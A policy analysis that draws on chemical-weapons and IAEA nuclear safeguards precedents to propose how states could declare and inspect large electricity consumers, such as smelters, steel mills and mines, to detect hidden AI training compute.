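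The first declarations were a bigger problem than the yearly updates. States had 30 days after joining to submit them. The United States ratified the treaty in April 1997, but Congress passed the law compelling companies to report only in October 1998, and the Commerce Department published its rules at the end of 1999. The American industry declaration arrived in 2000, about three years late. Britain had passed its law in 1996, before the treaty took effect. A 120-day deadline for listing large electricity consumers would likewise be realistic only if Congress legislated first.

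Many errors have involved sites that were declared by mistake. Some companies declared factories that only mix purchased chemicals. Others counted sulfuric acid, which contains sulfur but no carbon and so is not an organic chemical. According to the OPCW handbook, such mistakes cause a large proportion of all unnecessary OCPF inspections. The OPCW usually discovers them only when inspectors arrive, because the form contains so little information.

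Other wasted visits came from outdated entries. Some governments left a closed plant out of their yearly update and assumed this removed it from the list. The OPCW took the omission to mean that nothing had changed, and sent inspectors. In 2008 it recommended that states replace the whole list every year, and most did. States now replace about 99% of entries annually, and the number of wasted visits has fallen.

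The OPCW keeps a plant on its list until the plant's state asks for its removal, even if the state files no update. The same rule would suit an AI agreement well, because a missed form would not take a closed smelter off the list.

The Secretariat cannot force a state to answer questions about its entries. The OPCW's *Industrial Declarations* (2008), an earlier edition of its guidance, describes what happens when missing information prevents the staff from telling whether a site is open to inspection. They send a reminder after 60 days without a reply, and after 90 days they tell the Executive Council, a body of member states. Under the same procedure in an AI agreement, a government could stall an inquiry into a suspicious steel mill for three months before any other government heard of it.

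These problems all concern known sites. The yearly updates do not show whether a state has deliberately left out a plant. The handbook mentions Schedule 2 and 3 sites that became known only after operating for several years, and OCPFs receive less scrutiny than either.

### Many sites with little connection to weapons

Governments and companies have long complained that the OCPF list contains too many irrelevant sites. Methanol and urea, for example, both count as discrete organic chemicals, but a plant that makes half a million tonnes of either a year is designed for one reaction and could not readily make sarin. A multipurpose plant that makes 250 tonnes of drug ingredients a year is much better suited to making it.

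The 200-tonne threshold therefore covers many harmless sites and misses some dangerous ones. A multipurpose plant that makes 150 tonnes of ordinary chemicals does not have to be on the list. Yet a state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, even for research and medicine, which suggests that the negotiators considered even small amounts of nerve agent important.

OPCW officials have acknowledged that only a minority of OCPFs have the flexible equipment that makes a plant relevant. From 2008 the Secretariat used a revised selection method that gave more weight to each site's characteristics, so that the more relevant plants were more likely to be visited. The method is limited by the declarations, which do not list equipment. The Secretariat has to infer flexibility from a product code, a tonnage range and the number of plants.

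Large electricity consumers would be easier to rank for inspection than chemical plants. Ten times the power can run ten times the chips, so a larger supply always makes a site more worth checking, whereas chemical plants with larger output are often less adaptable. The declarations would also show which sites had unused capacity. Inspectors could make most of their visits to big sites with idle capacity or a planned change of use, and few to small mills that ran at full load.

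### What inspectors have found

The OPCW has never publicly reported a weapons program at an OCPF. British inspections in 2025 ended with no unresolved issues, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, and the usual findings are wrong codes and addresses.

This clean record is hard to interpret. Perhaps no member has tried to make weapons at a declared ordinary plant, and the chance of an inspection may be part of the reason. But inspectors would probably have missed a brief attempt. If they visit 3% of sites in a year, a plant that spent six months making a nerve agent would have about a 1.6% chance of being inspected in that time. It would also get five days' notice, which it could use to clean its equipment, though sampling might still find traces.

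States that wanted chemical weapons seem to have used other places. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared a weapons program, and an OPCW team has been trying since 2014 to establish what the declaration left out. The OPCW reported that this work was still going on in 2024, when the Syrian government fell. Other governments already had strong reasons to suspect Syria, yet ten years of questions did not produce a declaration the OPCW could accept as complete.

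### The inspection that nobody has requested

Any member of the treaty can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, including sites that state left off its list. The inspected state gets 12 hours' notice, and a larger team may work around the clock for up to 84 hours. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. That veto is much weaker than the one in the MIRI draft treaty.

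The UK National Authority guide states that no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, and there were none in 2024. Britain and other countries have held practice inspections with the OPCW, and inspectors still train for them.

Some governments have probably had suspicions, since governments have accused one another of violations on several occasions. A failed challenge would embarrass the accuser and might expose its intelligence sources, and the accused could retaliate with its own challenge.

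This is good evidence for letting inspectors visit without an accusation, as universal declaration would. OCPF inspections happen more than a hundred times a year because a lottery picks the sites, so nobody has to justify the choice to an offended government. The convention's record also suggests that challenge inspections would rarely, if ever, be used to follow up on a smelter missing from the list. It might work better to let inspectors make a routine visit to an undeclared substation once they had measured its supply, without requiring a government to make an accusation.

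### Tonnes and megawatts

Tonnes of organic chemicals and megawatts of supply are both useful to a verifier because operators already record them and they roughly indicate which sites are worth checking. But the two measures relate to a violation in different ways.

An OCPF is listed because of what it made last year, which the negotiators used as a convenient sign of what it could make. A multipurpose plant that stops production for a year can therefore leave the list although its reactors are still there. A smelter would be listed because of what its power supply could run, so it would stay on the list through a shutdown. In this respect, the duty for smelters would reflect what a site could do, which is what the negotiators cared about, more closely than the chemical rule does.

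Secretly training AI at a smelter would also require installing more equipment than secretly making a nerve agent at a pesticide plant. The pesticide plant already has reactors, pumps and ventilation that could help make one, and its chemists have some of the skills. A smelter has electricity, land and buildings, but its furnaces and potlines can't train a model. The owner would have to bring in thousands of chips, along with servers, networking and cooling.

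This makes a smelter seem a less natural suspect, and its owner could reasonably ask why aluminum makers should answer for equipment they do not have. A chemical company can at least see how its own reactors might be misused. But the additional equipment a smelter would need makes each visit more informative. Inspectors who are shown a clean reactor and plausible invoices still have to judge what was in the reactor the month before. A hall full of servers would look different from everything else in a smelter. In five days, the owner could remove some of the chips from a large cluster, but the racks, cables and chilled-water pipes would be harder to explain.

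Chemical thresholds also stay useful much longer than electricity thresholds would. A tonne of sarin is as lethal now as it was in 1992, so members have had little need to revise the 200-tonne and 30-tonne limits, and have never done so. They first amended the schedules in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect and a year after attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on Schedule 1. An AI agreement could not wait that long to revise its threshold. At the 40% annual growth in computing per watt that Epoch AI estimated, a 10 MW site could do over 1,600 times as much computing after 22 years. The chemical treaty offers no precedent for a threshold that falls automatically each year.

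A power threshold can be set more precisely than the Convention's threshold of 200 tonnes of organic chemicals, at least if the limit on training runs is high. Negotiators can calculate it directly from the FLOP limit, whereas nobody could derive the 200-tonne figure from the amount of nerve agent that matters militarily.

Copying the OPCW's level of effort would not be enough. Its 137 OCPF visits a year, spread over 10,000 large consumers, would reach each site about once in 73 years. Visiting every site once in five years would take 2,000 visits a year. At the 8 inspector-days that an OCPF visit takes, that would be almost five times the inspection work the OPCW did in all of 2024, including its chemical weapons missions. A smelter might take less time than a chemical plant because inspectors would have no chemicals to account for, but the site would also be larger.

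Chemical verifiers can tolerate sparse visits partly because they have other chances to notice a violation. A state that makes nerve agent has to store it, train soldiers to handle it and eventually use it, and the victims' symptoms would be hard to conceal. A state that secretly trains a model can copy the resulting file onto a few drives and return the chips to storage, and other governments may never be able to tell where the model came from. To have the same confidence, inspectors would have to reach a site while the chips were still there.

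## Checking a declared smelter, steel mill or mine

When a state declares a smelter, other governments need evidence that the site is one. The table lists the possible checks from least to most intrusive, starting with comparing documents and ending with sending inspectors into the buildings.

| Check | What it can show | What would get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the entry with earlier entries, company reports, customs data and utility bills | Contradictions between records | A false entry backed by false records |
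| Balance the electricity used against the product made | A large load that the product does not explain | A load small enough to pass for inefficiency |
| Study satellite images | New halls, new cooling equipment, a closed plant | Chips in an old building, with cooling that looks industrial |
| Read the site's meter every few minutes | A constant load beneath a varying one | A load at a site that always draws constant power |
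| Visit the site | No large computing there that day | Chips that arrive later |
| Leave a sealed recorder on the supply | Changes between visits | Power that bypasses the recorder |

Comparing documents works best when some of them come from outside the government. Century Aluminum's *2021 Form 10-K*, its annual report to American investors, gives Hawesville's capacity as 250,000 tonnes a year and its 2021 output as 172,000 tonnes. A government making a false entry for that year would have had to match those figures or explain the difference. A closed state may publish nothing comparable. According to The Aluminum Association's *Powering up American Aluminum* (2025), the Soviet Union hid its aluminum industry inside its military sector, and its large unsold stocks were discovered only after the country collapsed.

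### Aluminum and electricity

A smelter passes a strong current through pots of molten salt containing dissolved alumina, a powder refined from bauxite. The current separates the aluminum from the oxygen, which takes the same electric charge for every tonne of metal, about 3 million ampere-hours. At 4.2 volts per pot, and with 94% of the current producing metal, a tonne takes 13.3 MWh. Voltage and efficiency vary only within a narrow range between pots, so a smelter's output is a good guide to its electricity use.

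Published averages agree with this calculation. AlCircle's *The geography of green aluminium* estimates that the world's smelters use up to about 950 million MWh a year, which is about 13 MWh per tonne if they make about 73 million tonnes. Fastmarkets' *LME WEEK 2016* (2016) reported International Aluminium Institute figures for 2015 of about 12.9 MWh per tonne in China, where smelters were newer and larger, and 13.4 MWh worldwide. An older or smaller smelter would use more per tonne than these averages, so 13 to 15 MWh seems a fair range to assume for individual sites.

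At 14 MWh per tonne, a smelter drawing 482 MW all year would use 4.2 million MWh and make about 300,000 tonnes of metal. If half the power went to chips, output would be about 150,000 tonnes short. If only 5% went to chips, the shortfall would be about 15,000 tonnes, and the smelter's apparent consumption would rise from 14 to 14.7 MWh per tonne, which is within the normal range for smelters.

The 482 MW is the connection's capacity, but a balance should be based on the electricity the site used. Hawesville could make only 250,000 tonnes a year, which takes about 400 MW at 14 MWh per tonne. An inspector who assumed the smelter used its whole connection would get 17 MWh per tonne and might suspect a hidden load of 82 MW. The difference probably reflects spare capacity, older pots and other equipment on the site.

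The published averages leave out some of that equipment. The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* counts the power used for the pots, for converting alternating to direct current, and for auxiliaries such as pollution control. It does not count casting or the plants that make carbon anodes, the blocks that carry current into the pots and burn away. All of Century's American smelters make anodes on site, so their main meters would show more electricity than the institute's method counts. The institute also publishes company data only as regional totals, and its figures for China rely on outside sources or estimates. Inspectors would therefore need a separate baseline for each smelter.

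Purchase records can also overstate how much electricity a smelter uses. In 2000 and 2001, wholesale prices in the American Pacific Northwest rose to ten times their usual level, and smelters shut down and sold their electricity back to the market, according to The Aluminum Association. A verifier comparing their purchases with their output would have found very little metal for the amount of power bought. The balance should use metered consumption, with any resale recorded separately.

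A government could also falsify a smelter's output by buying 15,000 tonnes of aluminum, melting it and reporting it as the smelter's own production. At $3,000 a tonne, the metal would cost $45 million, far less than the 16,000 or more H100s that the diverted power could run. Melting scrap takes a small fraction of the energy needed to make new metal, so a smelter could also hide a load by reporting recycled metal as new. Century Aluminum added 20,000 tonnes a year of scrap capacity at its smelter in Sebree, Kentucky, in 2019. Reporting that much recycled metal as new could hide about 32 MW.

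Alumina deliveries would help expose this. Each tonne of new aluminum needs about 1.9 tonnes of alumina, so a smelter making 250,000 tonnes takes in roughly 475,000 tonnes a year, usually by ship, barge or rail. To support the false figure, the government would also have to buy alumina the smelter did not need and dispose of it. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already do this kind of accounting at sites that handle scheduled chemicals. The UK National Authority describes a mass balance covering production, consumption, trade, waste and losses over one to three years.

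Idle potlines, the long rows of connected pots, could free much more power than small efficiency gains. Argus Media's *Hawesville woes hit Century Aluminum shipments* (2019) reported that restarting three of Hawesville's five potlines would add 150,000 tonnes a year, so each made about 50,000 tonnes a year and drew about 80 MW. Smelters can leave potlines idle for years. S&P Global reported that Century's Mt. Holly smelter in South Carolina had run at about half capacity since a 2015 agreement with its power supplier. In 2025, The Aluminum Association reported that the American industry was running at 53% of installed capacity, with about 600,000 tonnes a year idle. Running that idle capacity would take about 960 MW.

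If the state reported electricity use honestly, replacing a potline with 80 MW of chips would show up clearly in the balance. A state that claimed the potline was still running would have to falsify production records, and inspectors could check the claim by looking at the pots.

### Steel from an arc furnace

An arc furnace uses far less electricity per tonne than a smelter because it mostly melts existing metal. *Feature Engineering to Embed Process Knowledge* (Zhuo, Al-Harbi and Pistorius, 2024) gives an average of about 440 kWh per tonne for American furnaces. A mill making a million tonnes a year would therefore use about 440,000 MWh in its furnaces, an average of 50 MW. The rolling mill and other equipment also use electricity, so inspectors would need to read the furnace's own meter.

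Modern furnaces commonly average between 400 and 500 kWh per tonne. At a million tonnes a year, the difference between those figures is 100,000 MWh, or about 11 MW of continuous load.

Much of this variation has causes that inspectors could check. Zhuo and colleagues cite an equation from a European research project that starts at 300 kWh per tonne and adjusts for the way a furnace works:

- it subtracts 300 kWh for each tonne of molten iron charged per tonne of steel;
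- it adds 80 kWh for each tonne of direct-reduced iron (ore turned to metal without melting) per tonne of steel;
- it adds 0.85 kWh for each minute between one batch and the next.

The full equation also corrects for the yield of metal, the slag-forming materials, the temperature of the steel, and the gas and oxygen used. If a mill charged 0.3 tonnes of molten iron per tonne of steel but told inspectors it had charged only cold scrap, the equation would overestimate the furnace's electricity use by 90 kWh per tonne. At a million tonnes of steel a year, that difference would be enough to run about 10 MW of chips. Inspectors could look for a nearby source of molten iron, since a mill without a blast furnace would have trouble getting it.

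The equation needs adjustment for each plant. Zhuo and colleagues analyzed about 700 batches from a furnace fed mostly with direct-reduced iron. The fitted effect of that iron was 193 kWh per tonne instead of 80, and the gas burners seemed to raise electricity use, which makes little physical sense. When the researchers used the quantities of slag and carbon instead, most of the effects were close to what physics predicts. A machine-learning model using those quantities had a typical error of 18.6 kWh per tonne for a batch, compared with 23 to 25 for the simpler models.

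An error of 18.6 to 25 kWh per tonne in the same direction on every batch would mask a load of 2 to 3 MW at a million-tonne mill. Random errors would mostly cancel over the mill's roughly 6,500 batches a year, but lasting changes in the feed or in working practice would not, so 2 to 3 MW is a cautious figure for a mill that has given inspectors detailed and honest data. The operator's first year of data also needs to be honest, because the model would count the electricity used by any chips already running then as part of making steel.

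Meter readings every minute or so would give a more direct test. The furnace that Zhuo and colleagues studied typically completed a batch every 74 minutes. It drew power while melting and stopped while workers emptied and refilled it. A bank of chips would add a constant amount to the site's demand, even during these pauses. Inspectors could compare demand during the pauses over several months and ask about any lasting increase.

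This test would reveal much less at a smelter, because a smelter's demand is nearly as constant as that of chips and the owner could reduce power to the pots while starting up the chips.

### Ore and bitcoin

A mine's electricity use is harder to check against its metal output because it depends mainly on how much rock the mine digs and grinds, and only a little of that rock is the metal it sells. Suppose a copper mine grinds 100,000 tonnes of ore a day at 20 kWh per tonne. If the ore is 0.5% copper and the mine recovers all of it, the mine produces 500 tonnes of copper a day and uses 2,000 MWh for grinding. If its owner claimed the ore was only 0.4% copper, the same 500 tonnes would seem to require 125,000 tonnes of ore and 2,500 MWh. The extra 500 MWh a day could run about 21 MW of chips.

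Inspectors could ask for the weight of the ore as well as the metal. Many mines weigh ore on the conveyor belts that feed the grinding mills, and the waste rock and the slurry left after grinding give another rough measure. But ore from different parts of one pit varies in hardness. If harder ore took 10% more energy to grind, this mine would need another 8 MW. The power needed for pumping and ventilation also changes as a mine gets deeper. A separate meter on the grinding mills would reduce the uncertainty, though inspectors would still have to account for the electricity used elsewhere on the site.

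The next table compares the loads that ordinary uncertainty could hide. The last column assumes that the hidden load is Rubin chips running at half their FP16 peak, as in the earlier threshold calculations. The uncertainties for the smelter and the mine are assumed for illustration.

| Site and comparison | Uncertainty | Load it could mask | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smelter, 250,000 tonnes a year, against industry figures | 13 to 15 MWh per tonne | 57 MW | 8 months |
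| Same smelter, against its own past record | 2% | 8 MW | 5 years |
| Steel mill, 1 million tonnes a year, against industry figures | 400 to 500 kWh per tonne | 11 MW | 3.5 years |
| Same mill, against a model of its furnace | 19 to 25 kWh per tonne | 2 to 3 MW | 14 to 19 years |
| Copper mine, 100,000 tonnes of ore a day, judged by its copper | 0.4% or 0.5% copper in the ore | 21 MW | 1.9 years |
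| Same mine, judged by weighed ore | 10% in hardness | 8 MW | 4.8 years |

For a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the balance would be a useful test at most of these sites, but industry averages alone would be too imprecise for a smelter. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, every time in the table would be a tenth as long. Even the smelter with a good record of its own could then hide enough chips to break the limit in six months.

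Inspectors could check a bitcoin mine, which has no physical product to weigh, by comparing its electricity use with its payments from a mining pool. The mine's machines make an enormous number of guesses, called hashes, and the bitcoin network rewards the owner for a small share of them. Most owners join a pool, which pays them according to the hashes they contribute.

A mine's owner could easily defeat the comparison. A 100 MW mine with machines that use 20 joules per trillion hashes makes 5 million trillion hashes a second. If the owner secretly installed machines that use 15 joules, the mine could make as many hashes with 75 MW and earn the same payments, leaving 25 MW for AI chips. The owner could also credit the site with hashes made elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore have to look at the machines, which differ visibly from AI servers. Bitcoin machines are usually small boxes with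 a power cable and an ordinary network cable, while AI servers used for training need thick bundles of fast links between them.

### What inspectors need to see

Inspectors visiting a smelter have to establish that no large group of AI chips is running there, not how well the smelter makes aluminum. Such chips need power, cooling and data links, all of which take up space.

Inspectors could begin with a site map and the electrical drawing that shows how power gets from the incoming lines to each building. Comparing the map with a recent satellite image would show whether the operator had left out a building. They could then read the current on every outgoing cable at the main substation. If the site were drawing 400 MW and 370 MW of that went to the potlines, they would have to account for the other 30 MW by following the cables to the anode plant, the casting hall, the compressors and any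 other equipment.

Inspectors would still need to look at the potlines, because someone could connect other equipment to that supply. This need not take long. Each pot in a line carries the same current, so inspectors can count the working pots and read the line's current and voltage. A line of 100 pots at 4.2 volts each and 190,000 amperes uses about 80 MW and makes a little over 50,000 tonnes of aluminium a year. If the readings match the power going in, inspectors do not need to know the composition of the salt, the design of the anodes or the settings of the control system. At a steel mill, they can watch the furnace melt a batch without learning the mill's alloy recipes.

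Elsewhere, inspectors would look for server racks, large bundles of optical fiber, chilled-water pipes, and transformers that feed no obvious industrial machine. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so inspectors should also trace each large cooling system to the equipment it serves.

The smaller the cluster inspectors must rule out, the more of the site they have to search. Ruling out 10,000 H100-equivalents means checking big halls, groups of smaller rooms and the main cables. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, 100 fit in a shipping container, so ruling out a cluster that size would mean opening every storeroom and container on the site, and a short visit might not be long enough.

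The rules for ordinary chemical plants give two to four inspectors up to 24 hours on site, which would probably be enough time to search most smelters and steel mills for 10,000 chips. A large mine might take longer because its buildings can be many kilometers apart. According to the UK National Authority, chemical inspectors sometimes split into two groups, and the company may have to open locked buildings. At a converted smelter, disused buildings would be among the first places to check.

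Under managed access, an operator could cover control screens and unusual machinery. The British guide also describes "random selective access", in which inspectors choose which building to enter or which files to see. This protects secrets well, but it is weak if inspectors choose blindly. If one of 60 buildings contains the chips and inspectors may enter only ten, they have a one-in-six chance of finding them. They should do much better if they first read the currents at the substation and choose the buildings with unexplained loads. They can also measure the current in a cable outside a room they are not allowed to enter.

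An inspection that finds no large-scale computing shows only that there was none on the site that day. Inspectors could check earlier periods using stored meter readings, invoices and delivery records, but the operator controls most of these.

### The chance of a visit

Suppose inspectors visit k of N declared sites each year, choosing them at random. The chance that they miss a given site in one year is 1 − k/N. If they make a fresh choice every year, the chance that they visit it at least once in t years is

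1 − (1 − k/N)ᵗ.

With 20 visits a year among 1,000 sites, a given site has a 2% chance of being visited in one year and about a 6% chance in three. The chance depends only on the ratio of visits to sites, so 200 visits among 10,000 sites would give the same result.

| Visits a year per 1,000 sites | Chance within 1 year | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 6% | 18% |
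| 100 | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 200 | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 500 | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |

A 90% chance of visiting each site within three years would take about 536 visits a year. If inspectors instead visited every site once before returning to any, 200 visits a year would cover all 1,000 sites in five years. But an operator they had just visited might then know that no one would return for years. Choosing sites afresh each year avoids this, although some sites would wait much longer than the average.

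Inspectors could also visit high-risk sites more often. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 sites have large electricity supplies, idle capacity or a recent change of owner, and inspectors make 20 visits a year. If 15 of those visits are to the high-risk sites, each has a 39% chance of a visit within three years, compared with 6% if inspectors treated every site alike. The chance at each of the other 900 sites falls to under 2%. With 200 visits a year, split equally between the two groups, inspectors could visit every high-risk site once a year on average. Each of the other sites would still have a 30% chance of a visit within three years, compared with 49% under equal treatment.

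A government could hide its chips at a site that inspectors score as low-risk. The danger is greatest if the score depends on the government's own declarations, because it could understate idle capacity or leave out a sale. Inspectors should therefore reserve a good share of visits for sites with low scores. They should also raise a site's score when its energy balance looks odd or its substation seems too large for what was declared, since the government has less control over that evidence.

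A visit can reveal the chips only while they are on site, and a training run may be short. If a site is visited at random times, r times a year on average, the chance of at least one visit during a run of d years is 1 − e^(−rd). The table applies this to runs of 10²⁷ FLOP on Rubin chips, again at half their FP16 peak. The first column of chances is for an average of one visit per site every 50 years, or 20 visits a year across 1,000 sites.

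| Power used for chips | Length of run | One visit every 50 years | One visit every 5 years | One visit a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 482 MW, all of Hawesville's supply | 30 days | 0.2% | 2% | 8% |
| 100 MW | 145 days | 0.8% | 8% | 33% |
| 50 MW | 289 days | 2% | 15% | 55% |
| 24 MW, about 5% of Hawesville's supply | 600 days | 3% | 28% | 81% |

Random visits are least likely to catch the largest conversions, because more chips finish the same run sooner, but the energy balance is most likely to catch them. A smelter that gave all its power to chips would stop making metal, and its operator would have to account for tens of thousands of missing tonnes even if it falsified its production report. A smelter that gave up 5% of its power could hide the load in its normal consumption, but its chips would need about 20 months to finish the run, which gives inspectors more time to arrive. Both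 checks could miss the conversion of an entire potline, because the run could finish in about six months and the diverted power would show up in the balance only if inspectors got reliable figures more than once a year.

Construction would also give inspectors more time. If the owner of the 482 MW site took a year to install the racks and cooling, and inspectors visited once every five years, the chance of a visit before the run ended would rise from 2% to about 20%. Removing the equipment afterward would give them some more time. But a state that planned for inspections could wait until just before the run to bring in the chips, and describe the new hall as an extension of the factory.

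The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection intervals would be too long to catch runs like these, even at the more closely watched Schedule 2 sites. Inspectors visit the British ones about every three to four years, according to the UK National Authority. The months-long computing that Baker and colleagues count as large-scale could start and finish between two visits.

Sealed recorders could fill the gap. Inspectors would put them on the incoming supply, on the output of any generators, and on the cables to the potlines or furnace, to calculate how much power went to everything else. At each visit, they would read the data recorded since the last one and check that no new cable bypassed the recorders. A month of computing would then leave evidence even if the chips had been removed. But unless the recorders also transmitted their readings in real time, inspectors might not learn of the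 run until a year or more after the model was finished.

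## Large consumers missing from the list

Routine inspections cover only the smelters, mills and other large consumers on the declared list, so they will miss any site the state leaves off. Suppose a state has 1,001 large consumers and declares all but the one that holds the AI chips. Inspectors could visit the other 1,000 every month and find every entry accurate. The list would be correct but incomplete, and adding inspectors wouldn't reveal the missing site.

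An entry can also be incomplete, for example if it describes a smelter but leaves out a building behind it. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq encountered both missing sites and incomplete entries.

### Iraq in 1991

Iraq had accepted comprehensive safeguards, under which a state declares all its nuclear material and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks it. In the 1980s inspectors went to the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad about twice a year, counted the declared uranium and found it all there. But they went only to the buildings where Iraq had declared material, while scientists elsewhere on the site worked on a weapons program. Iraq was also building a uranium enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, which it had not declared.

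The program became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. Even then, the first team to visit Tarmiya, in May 1991, could not work out what the plant was for. An Iraqi defector helped explain its purpose.

Iraq's Tarmiya plant enriched uranium with large electromagnets, which use a great deal of power, and its supply was on the order of 100 MW. If Iraq had been required to declare every electricity consumer above 10 MW, it would have had to list Tarmiya whatever it claimed the plant made. Leaving it out would have been a violation even before anyone worked out what the machines did.

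### What the Additional Protocol requires

The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, which a state signs on top of its existing safeguards agreement. James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes the protocol's aim as assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. States have to report much more than nuclear material. The table's last column gives a possible counterpart in a declaration of large electricity consumers.

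| Article | Nuclear duty or right | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 2.a(iii) | Describe every building on a nuclear site, with a map | Describe every building behind a large supply |
| 2.a(iv) | Report the place and scale of 15 kinds of related manufacturing, such as making centrifuge tubes | Report who assembles AI servers and who makes large transformers |
| 2.a(ix) | Report exports of listed equipment every quarter, and confirm imports if asked | Report sales of AI chips, transformers and large generators |
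| 2.a(x) | Report plans for the next ten years | Report planned connections and changes of use |
| 3 | File within 180 days of the protocol taking effect, then update by May 15 each year | File and update on a similar schedule |
| 4 and 5 | Give inspectors "complementary access" to places beyond the ordinary inspection points | Open other buildings and unlisted sites |

The duty to report manufacturing is the closest in spirit to declaring every large electricity consumer. A state must report a workshop that makes centrifuge tubes, even if the workshop holds no uranium, because a secret enrichment plant would need those tubes.

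Nuclear inspectors must normally give 24 hours' notice for complementary access. If they are already at a site for another purpose, they can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. Chemical inspectors have no such right at an ordinary plant and must negotiate access to anything beyond the declared units. The nuclear rule would suit a smelter much better, because a team reading the currents at the substation could notice an unexplained load and inspect the building drawing it the same afternoon.

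Inspectors' right of access gets weaker further from the declared sites. Under Article 4, they may selectively visit any place on a nuclear site to check that nothing undeclared is there. To visit a related workshop, they need a question about the declaration or an inconsistency in it, and must usually let the state explain first. Under Article 5.c, they may go to any location they specify, but only to take environmental samples. If the state cannot provide access, it must try to satisfy them at a neighboring place or by other means.

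Sampling can reveal uranium enrichment years later because the process leaves tiny particles that a laboratory can identify. Chips leave no equivalent residue, so an AI agreement would need a right to enter and inspect unlisted sites, or at least to measure their electricity supply.

### What nuclear inspectors may conclude

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on June 30, 2025. Of these, 144 also had an Additional Protocol in force and 47 did not.

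If a state has only a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA concludes at most that the state's *declared* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. If the state also has the protocol, the IAEA may eventually reach the "broader conclusion" that *all* of the state's nuclear material did, provided the agency has found no sign that declared material was diverted and no sign of undeclared material or activities. This is a judgment based on finding nothing, so its strength depends on how thorough the search was.

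The agency is slow to make that judgment. In a 2026 statement to the IAEA's board, the EU said that 75 states had the broader conclusion and another 63 had both agreements but were still under evaluation. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows that some states' protocols have been in force for two decades or more, but it does not show which of those states are still waiting for the conclusion.

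Those 75 and 63 states are the 138 with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. The other six protocols belong to the five recognized nuclear powers and India, whose agreements cover only part of their nuclear activity. So the United States and China, which any AI agreement would have to include, have never had their nuclear declarations checked for completeness.

The IAEA also tries to work out where a violation would be most likely. For each state, analysts list the routes it could take to obtain material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take. Experts from member states helped the agency define a model undeclared plant with standard processing times and specify the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build one. Routes that take two years or less count as near-term, and the shorter ones get more verification. For the undeclared steps on a route, the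 agency relies mainly on complementary access and analysis at headquarters.

A verifier of an AI agreement could do the same with chips and power supplies. It would give little attention to a country with few AI chips and no means of getting more, however many smelters it had, and much more to a country with a chip industry and a dozen idle industrial connections. The time categories would have to be much shorter, since a large site can finish a 10²⁷ FLOP run in months. The IAEA says its revised method hardly changed the total number of field activities, so this kind of analysis mostly redirects effort and does not require a bigger inspectorate.

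Under IAEA safeguards, countries with little or no nuclear material can sign a "small quantities protocol". The original version suspended both their duty to submit a first inventory and the agency's right to verify it. Thirteen states still had that version in mid-2025, and the IAEA draws no conclusion about them because it can't tell a country with almost no nuclear material from one that hasn't reported what it has. This is a further reason to make every member of an AI agreement file a declaration, and to let inspectors visit even those that report no large consumers.

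Assurance that a declaration is complete is also the first thing lost when a state stops cooperating. Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from January 2016 and stopped in February 2021. By June 2026 even the declared material was in doubt. In a statement published in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States said that inspectors had not been to Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan for a year. The IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that included 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. It had warned Iran of this in a letter in January (IAEA, 2026). Iran replied that attacks on the country and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable.

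The four governments also complained that Iran was not applying "modified Code 3.1", which obliges a state to report a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. The older rule required design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. For a site being converted to AI computing, requiring a declaration 180 days before the chips arrive would already be better than the chemical rules, but requiring it as soon as the decision is made would give other governments time to watch the construction.

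### Checking the list against outside evidence

According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), the IAEA compares what a state reports with what inspectors collect and with other information, including news, trade data and tips from other governments. For this last category, an internal database automatically gathers articles, company announcements and images, and refreshes twice a day. Analysts, each responsible for a set of countries, confirm or discard the entries by hand, which takes them between five minutes and an hour a day. Krawec thinks independent researchers could soon build a similar database for AI, because they would not need any government's consent.

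A database of large electricity consumers could start from company reports, grid maps, environmental permits and announcements of new substations. Harder tests for missing consumers need someone's cooperation.

| Test | Whose cooperation it needs | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Utility and grid records | The utility or grid operator, and usually its government | A large customer missing from the list |
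| Satellite images of substations and cooling plant | Nobody's in the inspected state | An unlisted supply, new halls or unusual cooling |
| Photographs from aircraft | The state, which controls its airspace | The same, in finer detail |
| Sensors on the ground for noise and vibration | The site or its neighbors | Machinery in a place that is already under suspicion |
| Fuel deliveries | Pipeline, rail and port operators, or the exporting country | Generators running for long periods |
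| Equipment sales | Manufacturers and their governments | A transformer or generator with no declared owner |
| Whistleblowers | A person with knowledge, and a state willing to protect them | The purpose of a site, and the people who run it |

**Utility records.** A verifier could not detect a single hidden site by adding up a country's electricity and checking whether some is missing. China uses roughly 10 billion MWh a year, so a 1% error in the national figures equals a constant load of more than 11,000 MW. If such a site drew 100 MW all year, it would account for less than 0.01% of the total.

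The comparison becomes useful at a smaller scale. If an average of 500 MW passes through one regional substation and its meters are accurate to 0.5%, the uncertainty is about 2.5 MW. The utility could list the customers served by that substation, and the verifier could compare the names with the state's declaration. It would be better for utilities to send their lists directly to the verifier than through the ministry that wrote the declaration, since comparing two lists made separately would at least expose unintentional omissions.

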